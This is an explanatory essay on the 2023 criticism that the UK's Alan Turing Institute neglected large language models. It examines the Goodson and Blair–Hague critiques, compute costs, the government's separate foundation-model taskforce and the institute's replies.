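# The criticism that the Alan Turing Institute missed generative AI and large language models

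## What the institute was for, and what it had done on language models by spring 2023

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In 2023, critics argued that it had played no real part in the rise of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The best known were Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, and the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague. Blair and Hague wanted a new laboratory to replace the institute, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023).

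### A data science institute shared among universities

The Turing, as British researchers usually call it, grew out of enthusiasm for "big data" in the early 2010s. In 2013 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, recommended a national centre for data science. George Osborne, then chancellor, promised one in the Budget of March 2014, with £42 million of public money over five years. The government's news release, *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014), focuses on making the country a leader in analysing large datasets and does not mention artificial intelligence.

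The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, coordinated the project, and five universities led it: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London. The universities also had to contribute their own money, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners*. The institute opened in 2015, with its headquarters in the British Library. It added AI to its remit only in 2017, after Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended the change to the government in their review of the British AI industry.

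The Turing was legally a charity, but the universities and EPSRC had set it up as a joint venture, and it remained more a federation than a laboratory. When it published its new strategy, *Turing 2.0*, in March 2023, it had 38 partner universities and well over 500 researchers, each linked with a university. In *How not to build an AI Institute*, a hostile essay that draws on anonymous interviews with current and former staff, Muffett (2025) reports that academics who became Turing fellows kept their university as their main employer and often gave the institute no more than a couple of days a week. One prominent appointment fits this pattern. In May 2022, Mike Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was chosen to run a larger programme of basic AI research (Hertford College, *Mike Wooldridge to lead AI expansion at Alan Turing Institute*, 2022). He would keep working in his Oxford department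 while running it (University of Oxford, *Expansion of AI at the Alan Turing Institute*).

The institute also had full-time technical staff. Its Research Engineering Group, a pool of software engineers and data scientists, worked across its projects. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) describes the group as one that no university and few companies could match. EPSRC's core grant, which the review puts at £15 million a year, paid for rent, computing, management and some of the research. Partners such as the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the defence and intelligence agencies also supported particular programmes.

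### The models in question

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word. A network that does this well enough can also write essays, answer questions and produce computer code. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Large Language Models* (Minaee, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) surveys models with billions of them. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that its makers or others can adapt it to many tasks. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound or code.

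The terms "large language model" (LLM), "foundation model" and "generative AI" overlap. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts that advised the UK government until 2023, explained in *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) that LLMs are one type of foundation model and that both belong to generative AI. In practice, people use the terms more loosely, so any count of how often an institution wrote about LLMs has to include related terms.

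The technology dates from 2017, the same year the Turing took on AI. That year, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that relates each word in a passage to the others around it. The American company OpenAI built its GPT models on this design and kept making them bigger. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) gives 117 million parameters for the first GPT in 2018, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 in 2019 and 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, a roughly 1,500-fold increase in two years. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022.

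The AI Council cited estimates that training a system such as GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million. At the top of that range, training a single model would have used well over half of the Turing's core grant for a year. Testing other people's models, or adapting them to new uses, cost far less.

### Papers from before ChatGPT

The harshest version of the charge is Muffett's claim that, until early 2023, the Turing's output "did not mention language models at all". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the title of at least one earlier publication mentions them.

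*Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained during 2020 on 47,685 digitised books from the British Library's collection. The books were printed between 1760 and 1900 and contain about 5.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Three of the four authors worked at the Turing, which helped to fund the research. They wanted to give historians tools suited to the English of the period, since a model trained on modern text will misinterpret words whose meaning has shifted.

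The team built four kinds of model. Two of them, word2vec and fastText, are older methods that give each word one fixed numerical representation, whatever sentence it appears in. A third, Flair, reads text character by character with a type of network that predates the transformer. All three are small, and the team trained them from scratch. The fourth was BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018 and that learns by filling in words blanked out of a sentence. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Google's finished model, meaning that they continued its training on their own text. They began with books from before 1850, trained the resulting model further on books from 1850 to 1875, and repeated the step for two later periods, so that historians could compare the models from different periods. The fine-tuning ran on four graphics processors, the chips on which most AI training is done,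 and their memory limited the team to five passages per chip at a time.

The team was doing real work on language models, using a transformer, two years before ChatGPT, but on a much smaller scale than OpenAI. The version of BERT it adapted has about 110 million parameters. GPT-3, released the same year the team was fine-tuning BERT, was some 1,600 times larger.

The Turing's researchers were testing transformers too. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) examined where automatic detectors of hate speech go wrong. Three of the six authors had posts at the Turing, two of them jointly with Oxford. Researchers usually scored a detector on held-back examples from the dataset it was trained on, which can overstate the performance of a system that has picked up crude shortcuts. Röttger and colleagues instead interviewed 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote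 3,728 short test cases for 29 abilities, such as telling a slur from a harmless word with the same spelling. They ran the cases through two detectors built on BERT and two commercial products.

The results showed that the detectors relied on keywords. When a sentence negated a hateful statement, such as by saying that no member of some group deserves to die, the BERT detectors correctly classed it as harmless only about one time in eight. Google's commercial detector, Perspective, did so 3.8% of the time. The other product, SiftNinja, got 96.2% right, but mostly because it hardly flagged anything. It missed nearly all of the openly hateful sentences elsewhere in the test. This is useful evaluation work, but the systems it examines classify text as hateful or not hateful and do not generate text.

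Muffett may have meant large, generative language models, and the two papers are a much weaker answer to that claim. They show that people at the Turing were working competently with transformers by 2020, but both teams took a transformer from elsewhere and adapted it or tested it for faults. Neither team trained a large model, and neither paper is about systems like GPT-3. Two papers from an institute that ran several hundred projects in five years also don't amount to a programme.

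### A foundation model programme, late in 2022

By the end of 2022 the Turing had something closer to a programme, though there is little documentary evidence of it. The main evidence is the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo to ministers from that December. The council warned that the UK was "currently behind in LLM capabilities" and urged the government to build a national capability before the gap with American and Chinese companies widened. In one paragraph it reported that the Turing had been consulting public and private partners and possible users through its "Foundation Model programme".

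The memo also lists what those consultations had suggested: a large computing resource, a research effort on building LLMs, doctoral training, and some way of involving start-ups. A meeting with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, would develop the ideas further in January 2023. So in December 2022 the programme was working out what the country would need. The council mentioned no model that the Turing had built or was building.

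The council also argued in the memo that most AI methods benefit from having capability spread across many places, whereas LLMs need a "critical mass of resources and expertise" in one effort. The Turing had been designed to spread capability out, with researchers in dozens of universities. They also lacked the computing power of the big technology companies, as the council pointed out about academics in general.

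The institute's most visible activity in this field was a one-day symposium on foundation models, held in London in February 2023. The organisers had probably chosen the subject before the public had heard of it, rather than in response to ChatGPT. Maths4DL's *Exploring foundation models*, a notice from a mathematics research programme, lists the event for 14 December 2022, only two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and a conference of that kind takes longer than two weeks to arrange. A later notice, the Bayes Centre's *Exploring foundation models*, gives a February date but still names GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA as the best-known examples and does not mention ChatGPT.

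About 350 people came on 23 February, according to an attendee writing for the information retrieval group of the British Computer Society in *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023), and they seemed to the writer to include the entire British machine learning research community. There were seven talks and a panel. Percy Liang of Stanford University presented HELM, a scheme for comparing models, which then covered 34 models across 42 kinds of task. Several speakers dwelt on false answers, bias and cost. The attendee congratulated the institute and took away a "strong hint" that the UK should have its own foundation model, but was less impressed by a speaker who spent 25 minutes on examples of failure without discussing their causes. The conference shows that the Turing could bring the field together, but it reveals little about research inside the institute.

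The University of Oxford's *Foundational AI Research* describes a project, starting on 3 January 2023, to measure what models such as GPT-3 can and cannot do. One strand examined how far GPT-3 can reason about other people's beliefs, and another whether such models absorb human values and apply them consistently. The stated purpose was to develop "Institute expertise", almost certainly the Turing's, since Wooldridge's programme there was in foundational AI. (In the Turing's documents, "foundational" normally refers to basic research, not foundation models.) The institute presumably felt it lacked this expertise, since the project set out to develop it.

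### The strategy of March 2023

*Turing 2.0* set out the institute's plans for the next five years and came out four months after ChatGPT. Critics often cite its single reference to LLMs in 66 pages. That count is correct for the term "large language models", which appears once, on page 9, in a sentence that calls them "increasingly pervasive" and gives GPT-3 and ChatGPT as examples. The term "generative AI" does not appear in the document.

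A wider search finds three more passages, making four in all. ChatGPT appears again on page 10, as a glimpse of how AI might complement human work. Page 43 lists foundation models, beside digital twins (computer replicas of physical systems), among the technologies that would support the institute's research. On page 58, the institute undertakes to expand its basic research on matters of national significance, "for example foundation models". The first two of the four passages only give background, so any commitment rests on the list item on page 43 and the example on page 58.

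Elsewhere, the strategy organises the institute's research around three "grand challenges", in health, the environment, and defence and national security. Digital twins have their own research cluster, with targets that include a launch, collaborators and international partners. None of the 17 objectives is about language models. The passage on watching for emerging technologies uses quantum computing as its example. The strategy had taken months to prepare, so much of the thinking must predate ChatGPT, but GPT-3 was by then nearly three years old.

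The institute described its own past with the same emphasis. For the EPSRC review, which ran through 2023, it named five activities as its most significant of the previous five years: data-centric engineering, AI ethics and standards, its partnership with the defence and security services, short research sprints for doctoral students, and its annual conference, AI UK. Language models were not among them. The reviewers also highlighted other work, including a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice, but none on language models.

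AI UK took place that March, with more than 100 talks, workshops and demonstrations. Muffett counts one talk on generative AI, by Gary Marcus, an American critic of LLMs. The conference fringe included at least one more event, an online symposium on LLMs and the language sciences on 30 March, but Queen's University Belfast's *A Turing AI UK Fringe Event* names two of the university's own academics as the organisers. Meanwhile, the Turing helped explain the technology to the press at a joint briefing that the Science Media Centre lists as *ChatGPT and other language models*.

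In April 2023 the AI Council returned to the subject in a longer briefing for the government. It now wanted a national capability to test foundation models, encourage their responsible use, support British companies and serve national security. One annex proposed an "AI proving ground", modelled on the American aeronautics committee that tested aircraft for decades before it became part of NASA. Like the committee, which had not built the aircraft, the proving ground would test models without building them. This work would have suited the Turing, whose researchers had been testing and adapting other people's systems since 2020. The December memo had named the Turing twice, but the April briefing does not mention it. The omission may mean little, because the council described functions without saying who should perform them. But by then the government had announced a separate taskforce on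 foundation models.

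## The criticism of May and June 2023

Within eight weeks of the taskforce announcement, two texts publicly criticised the Turing's thin record on language models. One was a post in a newsletter for working data scientists. The other, a policy report by a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader, cited the post as a source.

### Martin Goodson's post

In May 2023, Martin Goodson published a post titled *The Alan Turing Institute has failed to develop modern AI in the UK*. Goodson was the chief executive and chief scientist of Evolution AI, a data-extraction company, and sat on the committee of the Royal Statistical Society's Data Science and AI Section, which he had chaired in 2021. In the post's best-known line, which Muffett quotes, he called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

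Goodson's colleagues read the post as being at least as much about the government as about the institute, although the title blames the institute. In the Royal Statistical Society Data Science and AI Section's *June Newsletter*, they summarised it as highlighting a lack of government support for Britain's open-source AI community, the people who build models and tools that anyone may use and modify. They also reported that it had reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

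Goodson was already making a version of this argument before ChatGPT. In 2021, when he chaired the Royal Statistical Society's Data Science and AI Section, the section asked practitioners about the AI Council's roadmap for a national AI strategy. The roadmap had put the Turing at the centre of its research plans, along with "moonshots" such as digital twins. *The UK AI Strategy*, the section's paper on the results, reports that on research and development, four of the 284 people who sent detailed responses mentioned the Turing, two of them unfavourably, and nobody mentioned digital twins. Better collaboration between universities and industry was wanted by 52, and 40 wanted support for open source, a term that does not appear in the roadmap. The section also complained that only four software companies were represented among the roadmap's 52 contributors.

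The survey is weak evidence about the quality of the Turing's research. The section admitted that it had asked leading questions of a biased sample, and it declined to make quantitative claims. The questionnaire had listed the institute as a possible subject, but almost nobody discussed it. That fits "irrelevant" quite well, at least for people building AI products, whose needs Goodson knew and shared. But it is weak evidence about whether the Turing was useful to hospitals, historians or the intelligence agencies.

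The post was not a verdict by the Royal Statistical Society either. The section's newsletters carried a notice that their views were not necessarily the society's, and the section's committee included Anjali Mazumder, who led the Turing's work on AI, justice and human rights. In the same month as the post, Real World Data Science (2023) interviewed Mazumder and Goodson together about ChatGPT.

In *An AI for humanity*, a talk to the European Commission that October, Goodson (2023) made clearer what he wanted instead. He called for a publicly funded project, modelled on the Human Genome Project, to produce AI that people outside technology companies could use, so that those companies would not keep the benefits to themselves.

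### The Blair and Hague report

The second text, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), had far more political weight. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank, published it on 13 June. It sets out a plan for reorganising the British state around AI, and only a few sentences are about the Turing. The acknowledgements list three people from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, and others from AI companies, universities and research institutes, but nobody with the Turing as their listed affiliation.

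Blair and Hague began their case against the institute with the government's official advisers, who they wrote had noticed neither transformers nor LLMs until ChatGPT was "headline news". As further evidence of this failure, they noted that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, the University of Cambridge and the government hardly mentioned LLMs or artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can).

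The point about advisers is broadly right. The AI Council's 2021 roadmap left out LLMs, according to Muffett, and the council, a government committee, drafted its memo on them only in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release. It could have noticed the subject earlier, because the information was easy to find. In September 2021 the volunteer-written newsletter of the Royal Statistical Society Data Science and AI Section was already pointing readers to a long Stanford review of foundation models, with GPT-3 among the examples.

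The point about strategies is also accurate. The Turing's strategy barely mentioned LLMs, but it was published four months after ChatGPT, when writing about them no longer took foresight. The omission is therefore evidence of slow reaction or other priorities, rather than a lack of foresight. Cambridge and the government also said little about LLMs, so it is an odd reason to single out the Turing.

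Blair and Hague then wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge of international AI developments". They argued that a shortage of money could not be the whole explanation, because EleutherAI and Mila had achieved a lot on relatively low budgets. EleutherAI is a research collective that builds open-source language models. Mila is a publicly funded AI institute in Montreal, led at the time by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Blair and Hague's footnotes cite only Goodson's post for the judgement that the Turing had fallen behind, so the two famous criticisms of 2023 are not independent of each other.

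Blair and Hague's argument depends mainly on their next premise, that turning the institute towards modern AI would require changing so many of its staff that a new organisation made more sense. They argued that neural networks had been out of favour until about a decade earlier, particularly in Britain, so many senior academics had made their careers in other kinds of AI, and expertise in the newest methods had gathered in companies. They compared this with the 1950s, when molecular biology displaced older biochemical approaches to life. Muffett later described the same problem in more detail, saying that senior British computer scientists were strongest in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and in probabilistic modelling, and that deep learning barely featured in leading universities' courses between 2018 and 2020.

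That is a plausible account of British computer science, but Blair and Hague gave no figures for the Turing's own staff or their skills. Some of the institute's researchers had been adapting and testing transformers since 2020. Because most Turing researchers kept their university jobs, the institute could in principle have changed direction by choosing different fellows, without dismissing anyone. Assembling a full-time team would have been harder in an organisation that its member universities controlled.

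Blair and Hague therefore recommended winding down the Turing's AI work, redirecting the money to a new laboratory, and leaving the institute to concentrate on digital twins. Times Higher Education quoted the call to wind down its "functions" but omitted the preceding word "AI", which made the proposal sound like a call to abolish the institute. The practical difference might have been small, because AI had become half of the institute's stated purpose and digital twins were the only work the recommendation named for it to keep.

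### Sentinel

The new laboratory had the placeholder name Sentinel. Blair and Hague wanted it to develop ways to examine and control advanced AI systems, keep Britain's understanding close to the cutting edge so that the government had a trusted adviser, and support research into alternatives to LLMs that might be easier to interpret. Other countries could join. Within five years it was supposed to become the "brain" of an international regulator, loosely like a CERN for AI.

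They expected Sentinel to fail unless it had enough money to work at the cutting edge, freedom from normal civil service rules, a technical leader as capable as the head of a frontier company's laboratory, and tight information security. They warned that an ordinary public laboratory would struggle for the same reasons as existing ones.

This warning exposes a gap in the argument. If public laboratories fail because of low pay, slow procurement and cautious management, then a reformed Turing with Sentinel's budget and freedoms might have done as well as Sentinel, and Sentinel without them would have failed as the Turing did. The case for creating a new laboratory therefore depends on the claim about staff and on the related claim that Sentinel would be better governed, which Blair and Hague made only in passing.

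### Four things the institute might have missed

The claim that the Turing "missed" language models could mean that it failed to foresee their importance, do research on them, build them, or advise the government about them. An institute can fail at one of these and do well at another; for example, it could be the first to warn ministers that such models are coming without ever training one.

Judging by the word "develop" in his title, Goodson's criticism was mainly about building the technology. In their summary, his colleagues also complained that the state had failed to support other people who were building it, a complaint that fits none of the four neatly.

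Blair and Hague were mainly concerned with foresight and advice. They wrote much more about what the government had failed to see than about what the Turing had not built, and their remedies included dissolving the AI Council. They also made a criticism about research, in the phrase about the "cutting edge". They came closest to criticising the failure to build when they chose EleutherAI, which is known for its models, as a comparison.

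The Turing bears more responsibility for some of these failures than for others. Advising the government on AI was formally the AI Council's job, so the council is primarily responsible for that failure, although a national institute could have been expected to speak up. Research was clearly the Turing's responsibility. Whether building was too depends partly on whether the Turing could have afforded to build anything worthwhile, and the critics' comparisons support different answers to that question.

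### DeepMind and Mila

Blair and Hague used DeepMind's budget to show the cost of cutting-edge AI work, though they did not directly compare the Turing with DeepMind. They put the budget at about £1 billion a year before DeepMind merged with Google's other AI team in 2023, with most of it going on salaries and computing. The Turing's core grant was £15 million a year, so DeepMind had nearly 70 times as much. Counting the Turing's other income narrows the gap a little. Muffett puts the institute's total spending in its first decade at over £250 million, or roughly £25 million a year, still about a fortieth of DeepMind's budget.

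The whole country was in a similar position. Blair and Hague estimated that the government spent £200 million to £300 million a year on all kinds of AI, less than a third of DeepMind's budget. They also calculated that the British state would have about as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022. The Turing could not have closed a gap of that size by choosing a different research programme.

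Companies with this much money can also hire researchers away from universities. One respondent to the 2021 survey complained that British universities had led in AI until Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook "started poaching all the top professors". The Turing drew its researchers from those universities. Blair and Hague wanted higher stipends for doctoral students so that universities could compete with companies.

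Mila is a fairer comparison because it is also a public institute that relies on academics. In a footnote, Blair and Hague reported that it ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers despite a relatively small budget. One of the report's authors had produced the ranking with Zeta Alpha, an analytics company, and Blair and Hague acknowledged that such measures have "significant limitations". The footnote gives neither Mila's budget nor the Turing's rank, so although it shows that a public institute can do excellent research, it doesn't show how far the Turing fell short.

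Mila also had Bengio, whom Blair and Hague named as one of the few researchers who kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable. A government cannot quickly buy that advantage. The Turing took on AI in 2017, with universities whose strengths lay elsewhere. This difference supports Blair and Hague's argument about staff more than their argument about money. The comparison also concerns research, and Mila's highly cited papers are no evidence that it had built large language models either.

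### The cost of an open model

EleutherAI is the most useful comparison for the charge about building, because it trained a fairly large model with limited means. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe a 20-billion-parameter model that they released for anyone to download. They believed it was then the largest model of its kind with public parameters. Earlier open models listed in the paper have between 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

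A common rule gives a rough estimate of the number of calculations needed to train such a model, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two calculations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

The model learned from the Pile, a collection of more than 825 gigabytes of text, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models. At about four bytes per token, that is some 200 billion tokens. Training can go over the same text more than once, so a generous allowance is 500 billion tokens, or about two and a half readings. The sum is then:

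6 × 20 billion × 500 billion = 6 × 10²² calculations

The survey lists the hardware as twelve servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 96. If each GPU performed 100 trillion useful calculations per second, about a third of its theoretical maximum, the job would take around 167,000 GPU-hours, or 72 days on all 96. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, it would cost between $330,000 and $670,000. The higher figure is less than 4% of the Turing's core grant for one year.

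EleutherAI did not pay that bill, because CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided the GPUs (EleutherAI, 2022). The estimate also leaves out the year of shipping delays, technical trouble and "aggressively boring debugging" that EleutherAI described when it announced the model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* has 17 authors. If an employer had paid each of them £60,000 for a year's work, salaries would have come to about £1 million, more than the computing. So the "relatively low" budget that impressed Blair and Hague depended partly on CoreWeave's generosity, and a public institute copying the project would have needed perhaps £1.5 million.

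That is still only a tenth of the core grant. Much of the grant was already committed, but an institute that considered language models a priority could have found the money or asked its funders for it. The critics were right on the narrow point that cost did not prevent the Turing from training a sizeable open model by 2022.

Such a model would not have put Britain at the cutting edge, however. GPT-3 was almost nine times larger and two years older, and Blair and Hague themselves put the cost of training OpenAI's models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main benefit would have been a public-sector team with experience of training a large model, which could have told ministers what the next ones might do and what they would cost.

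Elsewhere, Blair and Hague's report gives a better example of public investment, Bloom, though they did not use it against the Turing. Bloom was an open multilingual model from BigScience, an international research project that began in 2021. The section's June newsletter names a French public computing centre among the project's leaders and calls Bloom "arguably the first serious open source LLM". Blair and Hague wanted Britain to fund something similar, and mentioned an open-source version of Meta's LLaMA model that had cost £1.5 million to train. They thought even a constrained state could afford this.

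### Whether a public institute should have built one

A defender of the Turing could accept this criticism and still question why a public institute should copy companies. Companies already had strong incentives to build LLMs. Public money arguably does more good where they have little incentive, such as in testing for harm, developing models for historians or forecasting sea ice. Research also benefits from variety, since nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed. Research on neural networks continued through the decades when they were out of favour because a few people were allowed to keep working on them.

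Blair and Hague accepted much of this. They warned that it would be "myopic" to focus only on LLMs and foundation models, noted that LLMs might not lead to general intelligence, and wanted Sentinel to fund other approaches because companies were focusing so heavily on LLMs. Sentinel was to understand the frontier of AI without pushing it forward, except in safety, so the laboratory they wanted in the Turing's place would not have competed with OpenAI either. In a later paper, the Tony Blair Institute proposed something close to what Goodson had been asking for. It argued that Britain did not need its own ChatGPT but should have a national open-source AI laboratory that adapted existing open models.

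The argument from variety is a weaker defence for an institute that hardly looked at LLMs than for one that looked at them and deliberately chose other work. Testing models, explaining them to ministers and judging which alternatives deserve support all require people who know the dominant technology well. At the Turing, a project to acquire some of that knowledge began only in January 2023.

Another objection is that Britain had not missed modern AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was among the most celebrated scientific uses of AI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was also British, and its head of public policy described it to a Lords committee in published evidence as a "global AI company based here in the UK". These examples show that the country had a part in modern AI, but they are a weaker defence of the Turing, because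 both came from companies. Blair and Hague saw DeepMind's success as part of the problem, because they thought British AI depended too heavily on one American-owned laboratory.

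## How the institute replied, and the government's choice of a separate taskforce

Before Goodson's post appeared, the government had decided to get its expertise on large language models from outside the Turing. It announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023. On 24 April it committed £100 million to the taskforce, according to a note by the law firm Akin Gump, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). That was nearly seven times the Turing's annual core grant.

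### A unit inside government

The Taskforce began as a plan to build models. Ministers wanted a "sovereign" capability that public services could use, and Akin Gump took this to mean British rivals to ChatGPT. The unit would bring in experts from government and industry and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities*. The government based it on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce.

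In June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded Songkick, a concert listings website, and the investment firm Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI Report* since 2018, as Carter reported in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*. By then the emphasis was moving towards safety. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised AI safety research, work towards international standards, and enough delegated authority for the chair to make decisions quickly.

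Hogarth explained the job on 12 September 2023, at the first hearing of a House of Lords inquiry into large language models (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He told the peers that the core objective was "state capacity". Private companies did most of the leading work in AI and judged the safety of their own models, and he wanted people inside government who could check those judgements. When he arrived at the technology department, he found one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later he had ten specialists. Most of the spending so far had gone on recruiting people whom companies would pay ten times as much. The team was starting with the risk that AI would help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, and would work on better public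 services later, which Hogarth called "a sequencing challenge".

The government had just renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set out plans for an AI Safety Institute to test new frontier models, as Tarran (2023) reported in *Evaluating artificial intelligence*. The Taskforce became that institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

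Wendy Hall, whose 2017 review had led the Turing to take on AI, disliked the change of purpose. She told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October that she had supported the Taskforce because it was going to consider whether Britain needed its own LLMs. It had turned to safety instead, which she thought worthwhile but "very narrow". Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, a publicly funded body that helps companies adopt new technology, was warier of the computing capacity a national model would need. He said the first version of a Norwegian national model had used all of Norway's academic computing capacity for three months.

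Within months of getting £100 million, the government's own unit had put building models aside in favour of testing other people's. That makes it harder to blame the Turing, which had much less money, for not having built one. But testing was also the part of the work that best suited the Turing's researchers, and the government gave it to the new unit instead.

### What the decision reveals about the Turing's standing

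Hogarth told the Lords about the Taskforce's staff, reporting line and advisers, but didn't mention any formal role for the Turing. He named five members of the advisory board: Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal institute Blair and Hague had cited as a comparison; Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI; the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ; the deputy national security adviser; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. One of the peers, Dido Harding, objected that the board had no ethicist, though the Turing could have supplied several.

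His explanation was similar to Blair and Hague's, but more polite. When Britain wrote its rules on embryo research, he said, it could draw on deep expertise in the public sector and the universities. In AI, "some very brilliant academics" had left for companies, because that was where the money and computing were. It follows that university expertise, which was what the Turing had, was no longer enough.

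Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and former member of the AI Council who gave evidence in the same session, disagreed. He was "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, because he had worked with it for seven years and had spent much of that time trying to connect it with the Turing and with publicly funded research. He complained that ministers and the media had ignored what already existed, including a new £30 million programme on responsible AI. He also doubted the design, arguing that a small central team absorbs specialist knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation, and that experts who work alongside the people with the problem are better at getting the technology used.

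Lawrence had a point about existing networks, but the decision still reflects badly on the Turing. Ministers already funded a national AI institute with hundreds of researchers attached to it, yet when they needed AI researchers quickly, they started hiring from scratch. The most quoted critical essay on the institute goes further and claims that the government set up the AI Safety Institute because it was dissatisfied with the universities' advice. Alex Chalmers, an editor at *Works in Progress*, wrote the essay for his newsletter, Chalmermagne, and the version on Muffett's blog is a repost. Chalmers interviewed civil servants, which makes the claim plausible, but he doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular.

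The government's choice of a separate taskforce supports only limited conclusions about the institute. The government had announced and funded the Taskforce before Goodson or Blair and Hague published their criticism, so it was not responding to them. It also wanted a unit that took instructions from the prime minister and could connect AI companies with the intelligence agencies. The Turing worked with those agencies too, but as a charity jointly controlled by universities, it would have been an awkward home for such a unit even if its research on LLMs had been excellent. Chalmers (2025) himself later traced the institute's weakness to the government of 2010 to 2015, which he accused of handing science policy over to universities and research councils.

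Other bodies besides the Turing also lost influence. In its April briefing, the AI Council had offered to help the government respond to "rapid shifts in technical capabilities". According to Hall, the government disbanded the council in May or June, and in August it quietly let go the board of another advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Hall learned about developments in AI policy mostly from the press. Ministers seem to have been removing a whole generation of AI advisers, though the Turing survived.

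### Briefings, training and roundtables

The institute was gracious about the Taskforce in public. In the official announcement, its chair, Doug Gurr, congratulated the UK government on an "exciting investment" in a "transformative technology". UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* quoted Adrian Smith, then the institute's director and chief executive, as saying that such models could be "immensely powerful".

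Smith also answered the critics in 2023. Chalmers quotes one sentence of his reply in the essay Muffett reposted. In it, Smith listed what the institute had done about language models: numerous briefings for government officials, some training, contributions to several roundtables, and interviews with the press and broadcasters. None of this is research, so the sentence does not answer the complaint about research. But a hostile writer chose it, and Smith may have made a better case in the rest of his reply.

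Smith's count of events is more relevant to the complaint about advice, but it is weak evidence there too, because it doesn't include the dates of the events or what officials learned from them. Briefings held after November 2022 would show that the Turing was useful once ministers were already worried, but Blair and Hague complained that nobody had told ministers earlier.

Others had doubts about the institute as an adviser. Muffy Calder, a Glasgow computer scientist who sat on the prime minister's Council for Science and Technology, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she had always imagined the Turing as a resource for government, but that it was "not clear" it had managed to be one. Hall replied that she had never thought of it that way and saw it as a resource for the whole country. Silver said its founders had wanted it to help industry, which had proved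 very hard. Eight years after the institute opened, three well-informed and fairly friendly witnesses disagreed about whom it was for. Chalmers reports a harsher account from an anonymous former government insider who asked the Turing for technical analysis during the pandemic. The work took 18 months, by which time the pandemic was over, and the insider thought a competent team could have done it in one month. This is one unnamed person's account of a different subject, but a similar delay would have been a serious handicap in 2023.

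### The institute before the House of Lords

Jean Innes, who had joined as chief executive in July, gave evidence beside Hogarth at the September hearing. She supported the Taskforce without reservation. She said that most cutting-edge work now happened in industrial laboratories and that, given the size of their budgets, "we cannot do what we have always done". This was quite a concession from the head of the Turing, because Blair and Hague had given a similar reason for wanting a new laboratory. She claimed a more modest role for the Turing, as a partner that brought different kinds of expertise together and was ready to help.

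David Lipsey, a Labour peer, then said that people had long regarded the institute as the gold standard, but that he had noticed more and more criticism of its sense of direction. He asked Innes to summarise the criticisms and answer them. Innes asked to skip the summary. "I do not accept the criticisms," she said, adding that the track record spoke for itself. She cited the institute's work with the defence and security services, including a partnership with MI5, and a project with the University of Exeter and the national air traffic control company to make that service more resilient and less polluting.

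As she described them, neither example involved language models. Lipsey had asked about direction in general, so she was not dodging a question about LLMs, but the inquiry was about LLMs, and a good example from that field would have been an obvious choice. She instead cited the strategy published shortly before she arrived, which she had thought was "absolutely the right direction". That strategy barely mentions LLMs, but the institute had promoted it as a response to the "dramatic" rise in computing power that came with models such as ChatGPT, according to Research Professional News' *Plan responds to “dramatic” rise in computer power with large language models*.

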